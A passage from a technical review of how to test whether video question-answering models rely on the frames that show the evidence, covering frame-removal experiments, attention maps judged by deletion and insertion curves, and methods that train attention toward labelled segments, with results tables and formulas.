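Suresh and colleagues' experiment gives some idea of how redundant the evidence frames were. They kept the number of grey frames fixed and varied the share that had been evidence frames. As that share rose from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of 25, Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy fell from 56.6 to 51.7, 45.7, 40.3 and 34.4 per cent. If all the evidence frames for a question showed the same thing, accuracy should have changed little until almost all of them were gone. The steady decline suggests that many questions needed several different frames,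 although questions that fail at different points could produce a similar curve.

They also tested whether selected frames were sufficient by greying out the rest. Across the five open models, accuracy averaged 44 per cent with all frames visible, 53 per cent with only the evidence frames visible, and 26 per cent with an equal number of other frames visible instead.

Removing distractions could partly explain why models did better with fewer frames. But two of the five tasks ask for a time, and the visible frames carry written timestamps, so a model shown only the evidence frames can tell when the event must have happened. Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on the start and end of actions rose from 21.2 to 32.8 per cent when the researchers greyed out only frames outside the evidence. A sufficiency test should therefore not reveal the answer through the choice of frames.

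The 26 per cent is well above the 10 per cent that the models scored when every frame was grey. A frame that doesn't show the collision can still show which objects are in the scene, which narrows down the candidates.

A model's confidence is not a good substitute for either test. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) gave a model six frames from only the first or only the second half of each video and found that the model's confidence didn't track whether those frames contained the evidence.

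### Effects of unnatural inputs

A model rarely sees videos with blank frames in the middle, so its answer may change because the input is strange. Suresh and colleagues compared four ways of removing evidence on 150 questions. As before, the placebo was to remove an equal number of other frames. The model received the whole question at once, and the figures are values of $R$ in percentage points.

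| Model | Grey | Blurred | Black | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 20.0 | 19.3 | 24.7 | 11.3 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 18.0 | 12.0 | 11.3 | 12.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.0 | 15.3 | 17.3 | 16.7 |

All three models did worse without the evidence, however the researchers removed it. But the size of the effect varied with the removal method, by a factor of two for Qwen3-VL-8B, so a single value of $R$ is only a rough measure of reliance. Some of the variation is probably chance, since there were only 150 questions. The methods also change the video differently. Replacing a frame with grey keeps its place and timestamp, whereas leaving it out shortens the video and can make separate moments look adjacent.

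An answer may also change for no reason related to the frames. In *Counterfactual Sensitivity Is Not Repairability*, AlHamidi, Khanbayov and colleagues (2026) tested an agent that searches long videos for useful frames, has a model describe them in words and then picks an answer. They scrambled the frames the agent had found, which destroyed recognizable shapes but kept the overall mix of coarse and fine patterns. The answer changed 63.9 per cent of the time, but it also changed 34.6 per cent of the time when they repeated the process with intact frames, mainly because the descriptions came out differently. Only the difference of 29.3 percentage points can be attributed to the scrambling.

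For a single question, the result is much less certain. AlHamidi and colleagues ran each version $k$ times and subtracted the share of changed answers with intact frames from the share with scrambled ones. If $\delta_s$ and $\delta_d$ are the true probabilities of a change with intact and scrambled frames, the variance of the estimated difference is

$$\frac{\delta_d(1-\delta_d) + \delta_s(1-\delta_s)}{k}$$

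With the average rates and three runs per version, the standard deviation of the difference is 0.39, which is larger than the average effect of 0.29. With ten runs, it is 0.21. After three runs, 372 questions had a difference of exactly zero. After seven more, 180 of them had a positive difference, 70 had a negative one and 122 were still at zero. Researchers can reduce this problem by reading the answer probabilities directly, if the model makes them available and no randomly generated text comes before the answer.

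Scrambling may also leave usable clues in the frames or introduce patterns that confuse the model. AlHamidi and colleagues changed only the frames the agent had found, so an unchanged answer could still depend on the video in another way, such as through the agent's earlier notes.

### Whether "irrelevant" frames are irrelevant

AlHamidi and colleagues' agent gave 568 correct answers to questions with usable scores. For 293 of those answers, none of the frames it had found overlapped with the labelled interval. By the usual standard, more than half of these correct answers would count as ungrounded.

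But the answers in those 293 cases changed 32.5 percentage points more often with scrambled frames than with intact ones. Many of them evidently depended on the frames the agent had found, even though those frames were all outside the label. For correct answers with some overlap, the difference was 45.3 points, mainly because these answers changed less often when the researchers repeated the process with intact frames. Over all questions, the score was barely better than chance at predicting whether the agent's frames overlapped with the label.

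Frames outside the labelled segment might contain good evidence that the annotators missed, or just something that tends to occur with the correct answer. Labels are often uncertain. *Frame-Subtitle Self-Supervision for Multi-Modal Video Question Answering* (Wang, Zhao and Jin, 2022) describes the time labels in datasets such as TVQA as usually imprecise, and TVQA+ provides refined versions of TVQA's labels. On NExT-GQA, even people missed the labelled segment on about 14 per cent of the questions.

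A precise label can also leave out frames that show the answer. If the question is what a dog rolls on after catching a ball, annotators may mark only the moment when it rolls. But the grass might be visible in every frame, so a model could get the answer from almost anywhere in the video. NExT-GQA's annotators dropped questions whose evidence was visible throughout the video, but they could easily have missed cases like this one because the action in the question happens only once.

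Other cases are harder to classify. Suppose a child falls over and the correct explanation is that the snow was slippery. Snow covers the ground throughout the video, but only the labelled segment shows the child slipping. A model that chooses this option because it detects snow has used the video, and the snow is part of the correct explanation. But it hasn't established that the child slipped, and it would probably give the same answer if the child had tripped over a sledge.

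Blanking frames can't separate these possibilities, because an answer changes when its source disappears, whether that source was good evidence or a spurious correlation. A better test changes the video so that a different answer becomes correct, as Cao and colleagues did by swapping the two actions. For the kitchen clip, researchers could film a second version in which the woman picks up a plate, with a cup still on the counter at second 5. If the model changes its answer to "a plate", it relied on what she picked up, whether it saw this inside the labelled segment or after it. If it still answers "a cup", it relied on the counter or on a guess, and hiding the cup on the counter would help show which. This test avoids blank frames, but making such pairs for thousands of natural videos would take far more work than greying frames.

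## How to test an attention map against the model's reliance

If an attention map shows which frames an answer relied on, removing the frames with the highest weights should change the answer more than removing other frames. Researchers use deletion and insertion curves to run this check on attribution methods, which score each part of an input by its importance to the output. Attention weights are one such method, and in tests on text they have ranked anywhere from first to slightly below random.

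### Comparing two rankings

In an invented five-frame video, a researcher removes each frame in turn, restoring it before removing the next.

| | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 | Frame 4 | Frame 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Fall in answer probability | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.00 |
| Rank by attention | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Rank by fall | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 5 |

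Spearman's rank correlation is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. With $d_i$ as the difference between frame $i$'s two ranks and $n$ as the number of frames, it is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 18}{5 \times 24} = 0.1$$

We can infer almost nothing about a single question from this value, because 57 of the 120 possible orderings of five frames would give a correlation at least as high. The value also depends heavily on frame 5, which comes last in both rankings. Without it, the correlation would be −0.8. The two frames with the most attention account for only 0.03 of the total fall of 0.53.

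### Deletion and insertion curves

Removing frames singly can miss redundant evidence, so a deletion curve removes them cumulatively. The procedure is as follows:

1. Run the model on the intact video and record its answer and the answer's probability.
2. Rank the frames by attention, using heads, layers and text positions fixed in advance.
3. Replace the top-ranked frame, run the model again from the start, and record the new probability of the original answer.
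4. Replace the next frame as well, and continue until none of the original frames remain.
5. For the insertion curve, start with every frame replaced and restore the frames in the same order.
6. Repeat the test with other rankings, including random ones.

The researcher tracks the model's own answer even if it is wrong, because the aim is to find out what the model relied on.

Let $D(k)$ be the answer's probability after replacing the top $k$ of $n$ frames. The area under the deletion curve is

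$$\text{AUC}_{\text{del}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{D(k-1)+D(k)}{2}$$

The insertion area uses the same formula, but with the probability after restoring the top $k$ frames. A good ranking gives a small deletion area, because the probability falls early, and a large insertion area.

Suppose the intact five-frame video gives the answer a probability of 0.90 and the individual falls simply add up.

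| Order of removal | 0 removed | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Deletion area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By attention | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.667 |
| By individual fall | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.477 |
| Average of random orders | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.635 |

Attention does worse than a random order here, although its rank correlation was slightly positive. The insertion areas are 0.603 for attention, 0.793 for the individual falls and 0.635 for random orders. Some studies report the insertion area minus the deletion area, which gives −0.064, 0.316 and 0, in the same order.

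The insertion curve adds no information in this example because the falls are additive. In real models they often aren't. If ten frames show the same cup, the deletion curve may stay high until almost all of them are removed, while the insertion curve rises as soon as the first one is added back.

### Choosing the score and the replacement frame

Probabilities hide changes near 1. A fall from 0.9999 to 0.99 looks tiny, but it cuts the odds of the answer by a factor of about 100. Logits, the raw scores from which the model computes probabilities, don't have this problem, but the logit of option B can fall merely because the logits of all the options fall. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Adaptation*, therefore use the margin

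$$s = z_c - \max_{c' \neq c} z_{c'}$$

where $z_c$ is the logit of the option the model chose and the second term is the logit of the strongest alternative. The margin stays positive for as long as the model keeps its answer.

For longer answers, a researcher can hold the original wording fixed and recompute its probability. *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution* (Liang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does this for single words in image captions, keeping the preceding words unchanged. The fixed text shouldn't include any reasoning, because the reasoning may already contain the evidence.

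Removing information can also help a model. Gou and colleagues found that LongVA answered more EgoSchema questions correctly when they blocked attention in certain layers. Attention weights can't be negative, so a map of them can't distinguish a frame that supports the answer from one that counts against it. Chen, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On*, point out that a word's probability may rise and then fall as more of a picture becomes visible. Comparing only the full picture with no picture could miss both effects, so a test also needs the probabilities in between.

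The frame used to replace a removed one affects what the test measures. For video classifiers, which assign a video to a category, *MoCKEFA* (Wijayasingha, 2026) recommends repeating a neighbouring frame rather than using black frames or frames from other videos. It warns against interpolating the missing frame, because a good tool could work out where a ball was from the frames on either side and so restore the removed information.

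Replacing a frame with a copy of its neighbour can also restore the information if the neighbour shows the same cup, so this test measures what a frame adds to its neighbours. A grey frame removes the content completely but makes the input less natural. If a ranking does well with both replacements, the result is less likely to be an artefact of either.

### Results for whole video frames

Trędowicz, Kubaty and colleagues (2026), in *READ*, ran deletion and insertion tests on whole frames in VideoMamba classifiers. The results show how well attribution methods other than attention find the frames a video model uses. They don't show how attention compares with those methods, because VideoMamba models carry information forward in a running state and have no attention weights.

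Layer-CAM combines gradients with the network's internal activations. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a neutral input to the real video. MambaLRP traces the output backwards through the network. READ, the researchers' own method, splits the running state into contributions from each token. The table gives the insertion area minus the deletion area for the mid-sized classifier. Its last column shows how often the top-ranked frame fell inside the labelled step of an instructional video from COIN.

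| Ranking | Something-Something v2 | Kinetics-400 | COIN | Top frame in labelled step, COIN (per cent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.025 | −0.024 | −0.018 | 44.3 |
| Layer-CAM | 0.095 | 0.049 | 0.063 | 17.7 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.081 | 0.074 | 0.138 | 46.0 |
| MambaLRP | 0.184 | 0.139 | 0.253 | 47.3 |
| READ | 0.154 | 0.144 | 0.298 | 53.3 |

On COIN, Integrated Gradients was clearly better than random at finding frames that affected the classification, but its top frame was in the labelled step about as often as a random frame. Layer-CAM's top frame was in the labelled step much less often than a random frame, but its ranking still beat a random ranking in the removal test. Poor agreement with labels is therefore weak evidence that a ranking misses the frames the model used.

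Layer-CAM ranked the first frame highest in 71.7 per cent of the COIN clips, compared with 3.1 per cent expected by chance. MambaLRP did so in 67.0 per cent of the Kinetics-400 clips, but almost matched READ in the removal test on that dataset. A ranking with a position bias can still be useful, perhaps because the rest of the ranking is informative or because the classifier itself relies more on early frames. VideoMamba processes the first frame last in one of its two directions, just before it reads out the result.

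### Attention's rank on text and images

In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan compared raw attention with other attribution methods on decoder-only language models. They first found a flaw in an existing test, which keeps each word with a probability equal to its attribution score and measures how well the remaining words preserve the model's output. A method that gives higher scores overall keeps more words and can do better for that reason alone. On film reviews, random scores kept 80 words on average and got 0.132 on the test, while attention kept 17 and got 0.052.

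Their correction raises all of a method's scores to the same power, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share of words. For example, squaring scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 lowers their average from 0.50 to 0.36 without changing their order. A deletion curve for video avoids the problem if every ranking removes the same number of frames and every frame has the same number of tokens.

After the correction, when the test kept high-scoring words, attention came sixth of nine rankings on one of the smaller models and fourth on the other. When the test removed those words, attention came seventh on the first model, just below random, and fourth again on the second. On a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, attention came first of eight rankings in one test and second in the other.

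Huang and Chan also ran a standard deletion test, removing 5 per cent of the tokens at a time and recording how often the predicted category changed. In this version of the test, a larger area under the curve is better. DeepLIFT is a gradient-based method, and Value Zeroing measures what changes when a token's vector inside the model is set to zero.

| Ranking | Film reviews, Llama-8B | Film reviews, Mistral-7B | Questions, Llama-8B | Questions, Mistral-7B |
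|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.257 | 0.272 | 0.239 | 0.278 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.196 | 0.197 | 0.296 | 0.304 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.262 | 0.242 | 0.249 | 0.258 |
| Random | 0.177 | 0.189 | 0.229 | 0.234 |

Averaged over three datasets, attention ranked first on Mistral and third on Llama. But on the yes-or-no questions about a passage, the closest of these tasks to video question answering, it did worse than DeepLIFT, and on Llama it was barely better than random.

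The researchers took attention only from the last layer. That is probably a poor choice for video models, because blocking attention to the video in late layers usually has little effect. In another test, they removed words' content but kept all the attention weights from the original run, so the model couldn't redirect its attention. Several methods consistently beat raw attention in that test too, which suggests that some highly attended words contributed little.

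On still images, Liang and colleagues measured how well maps matched human-drawn object masks and what effect removing the highlighted regions had. With Qwen2-VL-2B, raw attention ranked 12th of 14 methods for agreement with the masks on one dataset. They report removal tests only for three other methods, so the low rank shows that attention maps match the masks poorly, but it doesn't show that they misrepresent what the model used.

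The removal results show why one measure can't replace the other. TAM, which scores each image patch by how strongly its vector predicts a word, matched the masks better than the simpler method CAM in both models below. Its advantage in the removal test differed between the models, even though its advantage in overlap was similar. The last two columns give the fall in a word's log-probability after removing the highest-scoring 10 per cent of the picture.

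| Model | Mask overlap, CAM | Mask overlap, TAM | Fall, CAM | Fall, TAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 21.2 | 27.4 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 14.6 | 20.0 | 0.12 | 1.07 |

Literature searches found no study that ranks frames by attention in video question answering and tests the ranking with deletion or insertion curves. Liu and colleagues came close by blocking the most attended frame, but they tested only one model, which was performing near chance. There is therefore no published rank for frame attention to compare with the results for text.

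### Attention, gradients and removal compared

The table compares the main approaches for a video with 40 timestamped steps, like the kitchen clip.

| Method | Model runs | Access needed | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 1 | Internal weights | Sinks, position bias, no negative scores |
| Gradients | 1 forward and 1 backward, or more | Internal values and gradients | Noise, high memory use, redundant frames |
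| Removing each step separately | 41 | Answers or their probabilities | Redundant frames, unnatural inputs |
| Greedy search | 820 | Answers' probabilities | Slow, unnatural inputs |
| Exact Shapley values | About 1.1 trillion | Answers' probabilities | Needs approximation, splits credit |

Attention and plain gradients are fast to compute. On Llama-8B, Huang and Chan measured 0.31 seconds per film review for attention, 0.63 for plain gradients, 6.45 for Integrated Gradients and 45.2 for Value Zeroing. Gradients use more memory because the model has to store intermediate results for the backward pass. In the largest VideoMamba classifier, Integrated Gradients needed 5.47 GB on top of the 0.51 GB for an ordinary run.

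Fu and colleagues show how to get one gradient score per frame in video question answering. They multiply each number in a frame's visual tokens by the gradient of the answer margin with respect to it, and then add up the absolute values:

$$I_t = \sum_{k,j}\left|\frac{\partial s}{\partial V_t[k,j]}\,V_t[k,j]\right|$$

Here $V_t[k,j]$ is the $j$th number in the $k$th visual token of frame $t$. In one example, a modified model's scores shifted from a phone call to two scenes that explained a death. The researchers describe this as a shift towards causal evidence, but the example doesn't show that removing those scenes would change the answer. Taking absolute values gives a high score even to a frame that counts strongly against the answer. If two frames show the same cup, a small change to either may hardly affect the margin, so both can score low.

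*Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) multiplies attention weights by positive gradients. This method still assumes that attention carries most of the information that affects the output.

Removing parts of the input works on closed models and measures reliance directly, but it is slow. Chen and colleagues search for the image regions that best preserve a model's output when kept and most reduce it when removed. On visual questions with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the search took 221 seconds per example, compared with 14.5 seconds for a gradient-based method, though it used less than half the memory. It improved the deletion area from 0.749 to 0.700 and the insertion area from 0.751 to 0.782. The search was likely to have some advantage because it optimizes almost the same quantities that the test measures. The comparison would be fairer if the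 test filled in removed regions differently from the search.

Shapley values deal with redundancy by averaging a frame's effect over every order in which the frames could be added:

$$\varphi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}}\big[r(P_i \cup \{i\}) - r(P_i)\big]$$

where $P_i$ is the set of frames that come before frame $i$ and $r$ is the model's score. In the earlier example with two views of the cup, either view raises the answer's probability by 0.58 if it comes first and by 0.02 if it comes second. Each therefore gets 0.30, whereas removing one at a time gave each only 0.02.

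But if ten frames showed the cup, each would get only 0.06, and a less useful but unique frame might outrank them all. To solve this, Wijayasingha groups neighbouring frames that the model treats as interchangeable and scores each group. Computing exact values for eight groups would take only 256 runs.

Pollard and Wray (2025), in *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words*, estimated Shapley values for frames and words in six models answering multiple-choice questions. On 50 EgoSchema questions, the video supplied only 9 per cent of the total contribution in FrozenBiLM, one of the NExT-GQA models. Their method could provide the reference ranking for a test of attention, although it replaces frames with zeros, which makes the input unnatural.

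### Controls for a convincing study

An attention ranking should first beat simple rankings that ignore the question, such as random orders, evenly spaced frames and a fixed preference for the middle of the video. Such baselines can be strong. In Trędowicz and colleagues' spatial tests, always choosing the centre of the picture hit a labelled object in 70 per cent of frames, compared with 66 per cent for Layer-CAM. Researchers should test many random orders and report the spread of results.

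Testing a model on a blank video shows how much its accuracy depends on the video. Suresh and colleagues found that greying every frame left accuracy between 0.0 and 7.9 per cent on their Charades questions. By contrast, *Accuracy Without Grounding* (2026) reports that three models still scored 45.7 to 47.8 per cent with a black screen on questions about whether an object exists. It also reports almost no difference between accuracy with the video and with a black screen on the temporal reasoning questions in Video-MME. No frame ranking can do well on questions like those, because removing frames can barely lower accuracy.

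The map for a blank video can also reveal position bias. Trędowicz and colleagues tested for this bias with random noise. In one classifier, MambaLRP's frame scores on 40 noise clips had a correlation of −0.72 with frame position, compared with 0.07 for READ.

Next, the researcher can keep the video but ask about a different event. The attention peak should move, and removing the frames ranked highest for the first question should harm the first answer more than the second. If it harms both equally, the map may only show which frames are generally informative.

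A related check is to compare the frames that correct and incorrect responses to the same question focus on. Du and colleagues did this on NExT-GQA in *APPO*. The average difference was zero for 20.1 per cent of the samples and no more than three seconds for another 23.5 per cent. Attention to the same frames can't explain why one response was right and the other wrong, though the model may still have relied on those frames for both.

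The researcher should choose the heads and layers on separate data and then keep them fixed, because some of a model's many heads will match the removal results by luck. Huang and Chan's comparison has a milder form of this problem. They chose the number of layers for their own method separately for each dataset and model, using the same kind of score they later used to compare the methods. But they always took raw attention from the last layer.

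As in other frame-removal tests, the researcher should remove together any frames that show the same thing, and compare the result with that of removing the same number of other frames.

The last control is to insert the evidence into the video, as Cao and colleagues did with their two action clips. To test attention, a researcher would take a model that can do the task, move the clips to different positions and check whether the attention peaks follow them. Adding a striking but irrelevant clip would show whether attention also peaks on frames that the answer doesn't need.

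## Whether training attention towards the evidence makes answers grounded

If attention weights reflect what an answer relies on, training a model to attend to the right frames should improve its answers and make them depend more on those frames. Several methods train attention, or something close to it. They have often improved how well models locate events, and sometimes how accurately they answer. But only the oldest method was published with a test of whether the answers then depend on the labelled frames, and in that test the dependence barely changed.

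### Gaussian masks

Xiao and colleagues proposed a remedy alongside NExT-GQA. They added a small module that takes the video and the question and produces a bell-shaped (Gaussian) curve over time. The curve has a centre $\mu$ and a width $\sigma$, both expressed as fractions of the video's length. It weights the frames before the model chooses an answer, and it also gives a predicted segment:

$$\big((\mu - \gamma\sigma)\,d,\;\; (\mu + \gamma\sigma)\,d\big)$$

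Here $d$ is the video's duration and $\gamma$ is 1 or 0.8, depending on the model. If $\gamma$ is 1, a centre of 0.6 and a width of 0.1 give a segment from 20 to 28 seconds in the 40-second kitchen clip.

The training questions have no labelled segments, so the module learns from the correct answers alone. This is a weak signal, because a model can answer correctly with a badly placed curve. The researchers therefore added a question-matching objective, in which the model uses the weighted frames to pick the right question from a list. The list includes wrong questions about the same video and about different videos. In the kitchen clip, the frames around second 25 should match "What does she pick up after closing the fridge?" better than "What does she put away?"

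All figures in the table are percentages.

| Model | Method | Correct | Well-placed segment | Both | Mean IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temp[CLIP] | Attention only | 59.4 | 25.5 | 15.2 | 6.6 |
| | Mask | 59.4 | 25.9 | 15.5 | 7.7 |
| | Mask and question matching | 60.2 | 25.5 | 16.0 | 12.1 |
| FrozenBiLM | Attention only | 69.1 | 22.1 | 15.8 | 7.1 |
| | Mask | 70.4 | 23.5 | 17.2 | 9.2 |
| | Mask and question matching | 70.8 | 23.7 | 17.5 | 9.6 |

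With both additions, Temp[CLIP]'s mean IoU almost doubled, but its grounded-answer accuracy rose by only 0.8 points and its share of well-placed segments didn't change. Longer segments would explain this, because they can cover more of the evidence and so raise IoU without raising IoP. The improved mean IoU is still well below the 21.1 per cent scored by returning the whole video every time.

Xiao and colleagues also repeated their frame tests on the trained models. When the models saw only frames from outside the labelled segment, Temp[CLIP]'s accuracy fell by 0.8 points, compared with 0.3 before the training, and FrozenBiLM's fell by 1.2 points, compared with 0.9. The training may have made the answers depend slightly more on the labelled frames, but the models still did almost as well without them.

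Few NExT-GQA questions need the labelled frames, so the test leaves little room for improvement. On the small group that do (GDQA), Temp[CLIP]'s accuracy rose from 23.0 to 30.2 per cent, a much larger gain than on the full test set. However, the researchers chose those questions partly because the original model got them wrong without the labelled frames, so a retrained model would probably do somewhat better on them anyway.

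The masks also depended very little on the question. *What You Ask is What You Ground* compared the predicted segments for pairs of questions about the same video whose labelled segments overlap little or only partly. The two predictions had an average IoU of 85.7 per cent with the mask and question matching, and 88.9 per cent with CRA, a later method that also uses Gaussian masks. The labelled segments had an average IoU of 21.3 per cent. The paper attributes this to the methods' grounding module, which takes in the question as a single vector alongside 32 frame vectors and then adds them all together.

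### Weighting words by the frames they attend to

Newer methods use reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several responses to a question, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to produce responses like the better ones. In *APPO*, from early 2026, Du and colleagues use attention to decide which words in those responses to learn from most:

1. The model writes eight responses, and each gets a reward for a correct answer and the right format.
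2. For each successful response, the method finds the three frames with the most attention.
3. For each of those frames, it collects the words in all eight responses that attend to the frame most strongly.
4. Words where the model's predictions differ more between responses get a larger weight in training.

The method assumes that successful responses attend to useful frames, and concentrates learning on the words connected with those frames. It doesn't reward attention to any particular frame.

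On NExT-GQA, the 7-billion-parameter model answered 75.8 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 75.1 and 75.0 per cent for two standard methods, GRPO and DAPO. Mean IoU was 32.9 per cent, compared with 32.0 and 32.4. Before this training, the model's accuracy was 49.9 per cent and its mean IoU was 13.5 per cent, so nearly all of the improvement came from what the three methods share, including a direct reward for stating the right time interval. IoU is calculated from the interval the model writes in its response, not from where its attention falls.

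Du and colleagues trained another version on different data, without the reward for time intervals. It answered 76.3 per cent correctly, with a mean IoU of 16.9. VideoChat-R1, whose training included localisation, had a higher mean IoU of 22.0 but answered 63.2 per cent correctly. A model can evidently become better at answering without becoming better at locating the evidence in time.

The full results for correct and incorrect answers to the same NExT-GQA question give the method's assumption about attention only partial support:

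| Average difference between attended frames | Share of questions (per cent) |
|---|---|
| None | 20.1 |
| Up to 3 seconds | 23.5 |
| 3 to 6 seconds | 17.0 |
| 6 to 9 seconds | 12.6 |
| 9 to 12 seconds | 7.8 |
| 12 to 15 seconds | 6.2 |
| More than 15 seconds | 12.8 |

Du and colleagues conclude that the key frames can be told apart in 70 to 80 per cent of cases. This figure counts every difference, however small, but two frames less than three seconds apart will often show the same event. Leaving out those cases reduces the share to 56.4 per cent.

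Even a large difference doesn't show that the correct response attended to the better frame, because the table compares the responses with each other and not with the labelled segment. The table also doesn't compare pairs of correct responses. If those differed just as much, the differences would reflect ordinary variation between responses rather than whether the answer was correct.

One of the paper's own experiments also counts against the researchers' view. They tried using only the frames that successful responses attended to and unsuccessful ones did not. This version averaged 49.4 per cent on the benchmark SEED-Bench-R1, compared with 50.4 when the method used all the frames that successful responses attended to, and 50.0 for DAPO, which doesn't use attention. It should have done well if those differences identified the key frames, although having fewer frames to learn from may explain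 part of its lower score.

The researchers show an attention map in which their model puts more attention on the crucial frames than the DAPO model does. They didn't test whether removing those frames changes the answer.

### Rewarding agreement with likely evidence

Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning as Intersection*, trained a model called VideoCFR to favour frames that are likely to contain evidence. Nobody labels these frames by hand. Each sampled frame starts with a weight of 0.1, gains 1 if it follows a scene change, and gains 3 if an image-text model ranks it among the best matches for the question. The weights are then divided by their total to give a share $P(i)$ for each frame $i$. The reward is

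$$R = \sum_i P(i)\,w(i)$$

where $w(i)$ is an estimate of how much the response used the frame. The researchers call it an attention score, but it doesn't come from attention weights. It measures how similar the frame's vector is to the vectors of the words in the response. Two vectors can be similar without either having influenced the other, so this reward doesn't measure reliance either.

The reward seemed to help. When the researchers gave every frame the same share, which made the reward constant and therefore useless, accuracy fell from 50.5 to 47.3 per cent on VideoMMMU and from 66.1 to 63.1 per cent on MVBench. It also fell on two other benchmarks but rose slightly on the remaining two. Some of this may be noise, since removing only the scene-change information lowered VideoMMMU accuracy to 46.1 per cent, below the 47.3 per cent with the constant reward.

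Liu and colleagues also examined the model's real attention weights. Frames with high shares made up 14.1 per cent of the input and received 19.5 per cent of the strongest attention weights. They don't give the same figures for the model before training, so the reward may not have caused the difference. They also didn't test whether removing those frames changes the answers. They acknowledge that such measurements can't replace a comparison with human labels.

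VideoCFR's training includes another reward that does involve changing the video. A correct answer earns a bonus if the model does at least as well with the frames in order as with the frames shuffled. Because a tie is enough, a model that ignores the order of events can also earn the bonus.

### Rewarding attention at the start and end of an event

*CAVE* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2026) rewards attention directly, but its task is locating events in time, not answering questions. The researchers first examined an existing model's attention while it wrote the start and end times of an event. In 22 to 33 per cent of examples, depending on the dataset, the model gave the wrong interval even though its attention near both true boundaries was above the video's average. These cases made up more than half of all errors.

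In their method, the model writes its start and end times and then adds two special tokens, one for each boundary. For each token, the researchers divide its average attention near the true boundary by its average attention on other prominent frames. If the ratio $\rho$ is 1 or less, the reward is zero. Otherwise it is

$$r = \min(\rho/2,\; 1)$$

If the averages are 0.06 and 0.04, for example, the ratio is 1.5 and the reward is 0.75. The reward decreases as the model gets better at locating the event. The table shows mean IoU on three test sets, in per cent.

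| Training | Charades | ActivityNet | QVHighlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attention reward | 48.5 | 43.3 | 54.3 |
| Constant attention reward | 48.9 | 46.0 | 58.6 |
| Attention reward that fades | 50.0 | 47.0 | 60.2 |

This is the clearest improvement from training attention among the 2026 methods. But the special tokens come after the stated times, so their attention can't have influenced those times. The reward must help indirectly, perhaps by changing parameters that the model also uses when it writes the times. The improvement shows that information about boundaries is useful in training, but it doesn't show that the model's answers rely on the attention it was rewarded for.

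Jia and colleagues also checked attention from the digits of the stated times, which the reward doesn't target directly. They compared pairs of outputs of nearly equal quality from models trained with and without the reward. With the reward, strong attention at both boundaries was more common among correct outputs and less common among incorrect ones, so the training may have made this attention a better sign of a correct answer. Their main experiments don't include a frame-removal test, which would show whether the attention also became a better sign that the model relied on the attended frames.

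*Attend to Evidence* (2026) trains attention towards marked regions in still images. The training worked better when the researchers applied the attention objective only to successful responses. Attention to the marked regions also increased in new images, but the training was meant to increase it, so the increase alone is weak evidence about how the model reached its answers.

### NExT-GQA scores in late 2026

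Grounded-answer accuracy has roughly doubled since the first experiments on NExT-GQA. The table gives results for several approaches in per cent, and the last column is calculated from the two before it.

| System | Source of the segment | Correct | Correct and grounded | Grounded among correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temp[CLIP] with mask and question matching | Mask and attention | 60.2 | 16.0 | 26.6 |
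| GroundFormer | Trained attention | 61.7 | 21.5 | 34.8 |
| Chain-of-Glimpse | Selected visual evidence | 77.9 | 32.1 | 41.2 |
| DiffGround | Frames named by the model, then widened | 78.7 | 35.0 | 44.5 |
| Human participants | Marked by hand | 93.3 | 82.1 | 88.0 |

A much smaller system, with 2 billion parameters, reached 25.4 per cent in *Multi-Agent Self-Improving Reinforcement Learning for Video Reasoning* (2026).

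Most of these scores don't measure attention. *Chain-of-Glimpse* selects objects in a series of frames and rewards both the answer and the quality of the selected evidence. *DiffGround* (Lee, Salimi and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-4o without further training. GPT-4o receives eight frames, answers the question and lists the frames that support its answer. The system then widens that selection to cover a complete action.

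DiffGround's results show that grounded-answer accuracy can change considerably while answer accuracy barely changes. With eight evenly spaced frames, GPT-4o answered 77.9 per cent of the questions correctly and had a grounded-answer accuracy of 30.5 per cent. With frames chosen to match the question and a likely action, the figures were 78.7 and 38.5 per cent. Widening the selection left the answers unchanged but lowered grounded-answer accuracy to 35.0 per cent, because the measure favours short segments. When Lee and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with Qwen3-VL-8B, accuracy fell by 5.8 points and grounded-answer accuracy by 15.1. The smaller open models often listed the same frame numbers, such as "1, 2", whatever the video showed, so a low score can mean that a model is bad at reporting its evidence.

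GroundFormer, the model in *What You Ask is What You Ground*, is an exception, because its segment does come from attention weights. Its design ties the weights to the answer. For each answer option, one set of weights $a_t$ spreads attention over the frames, and another set $c_t$ compares the options at each frame. The option's score is

$$\sum_t a_t\, c_t$$

so an option scores highly only if it does well at frames that also receive attention. Training pushes up this score for the correct option. The average IoU between predictions for different questions fell to 28.2 per cent, close to the labelled segments' 21.3, so the attention does respond to the question.

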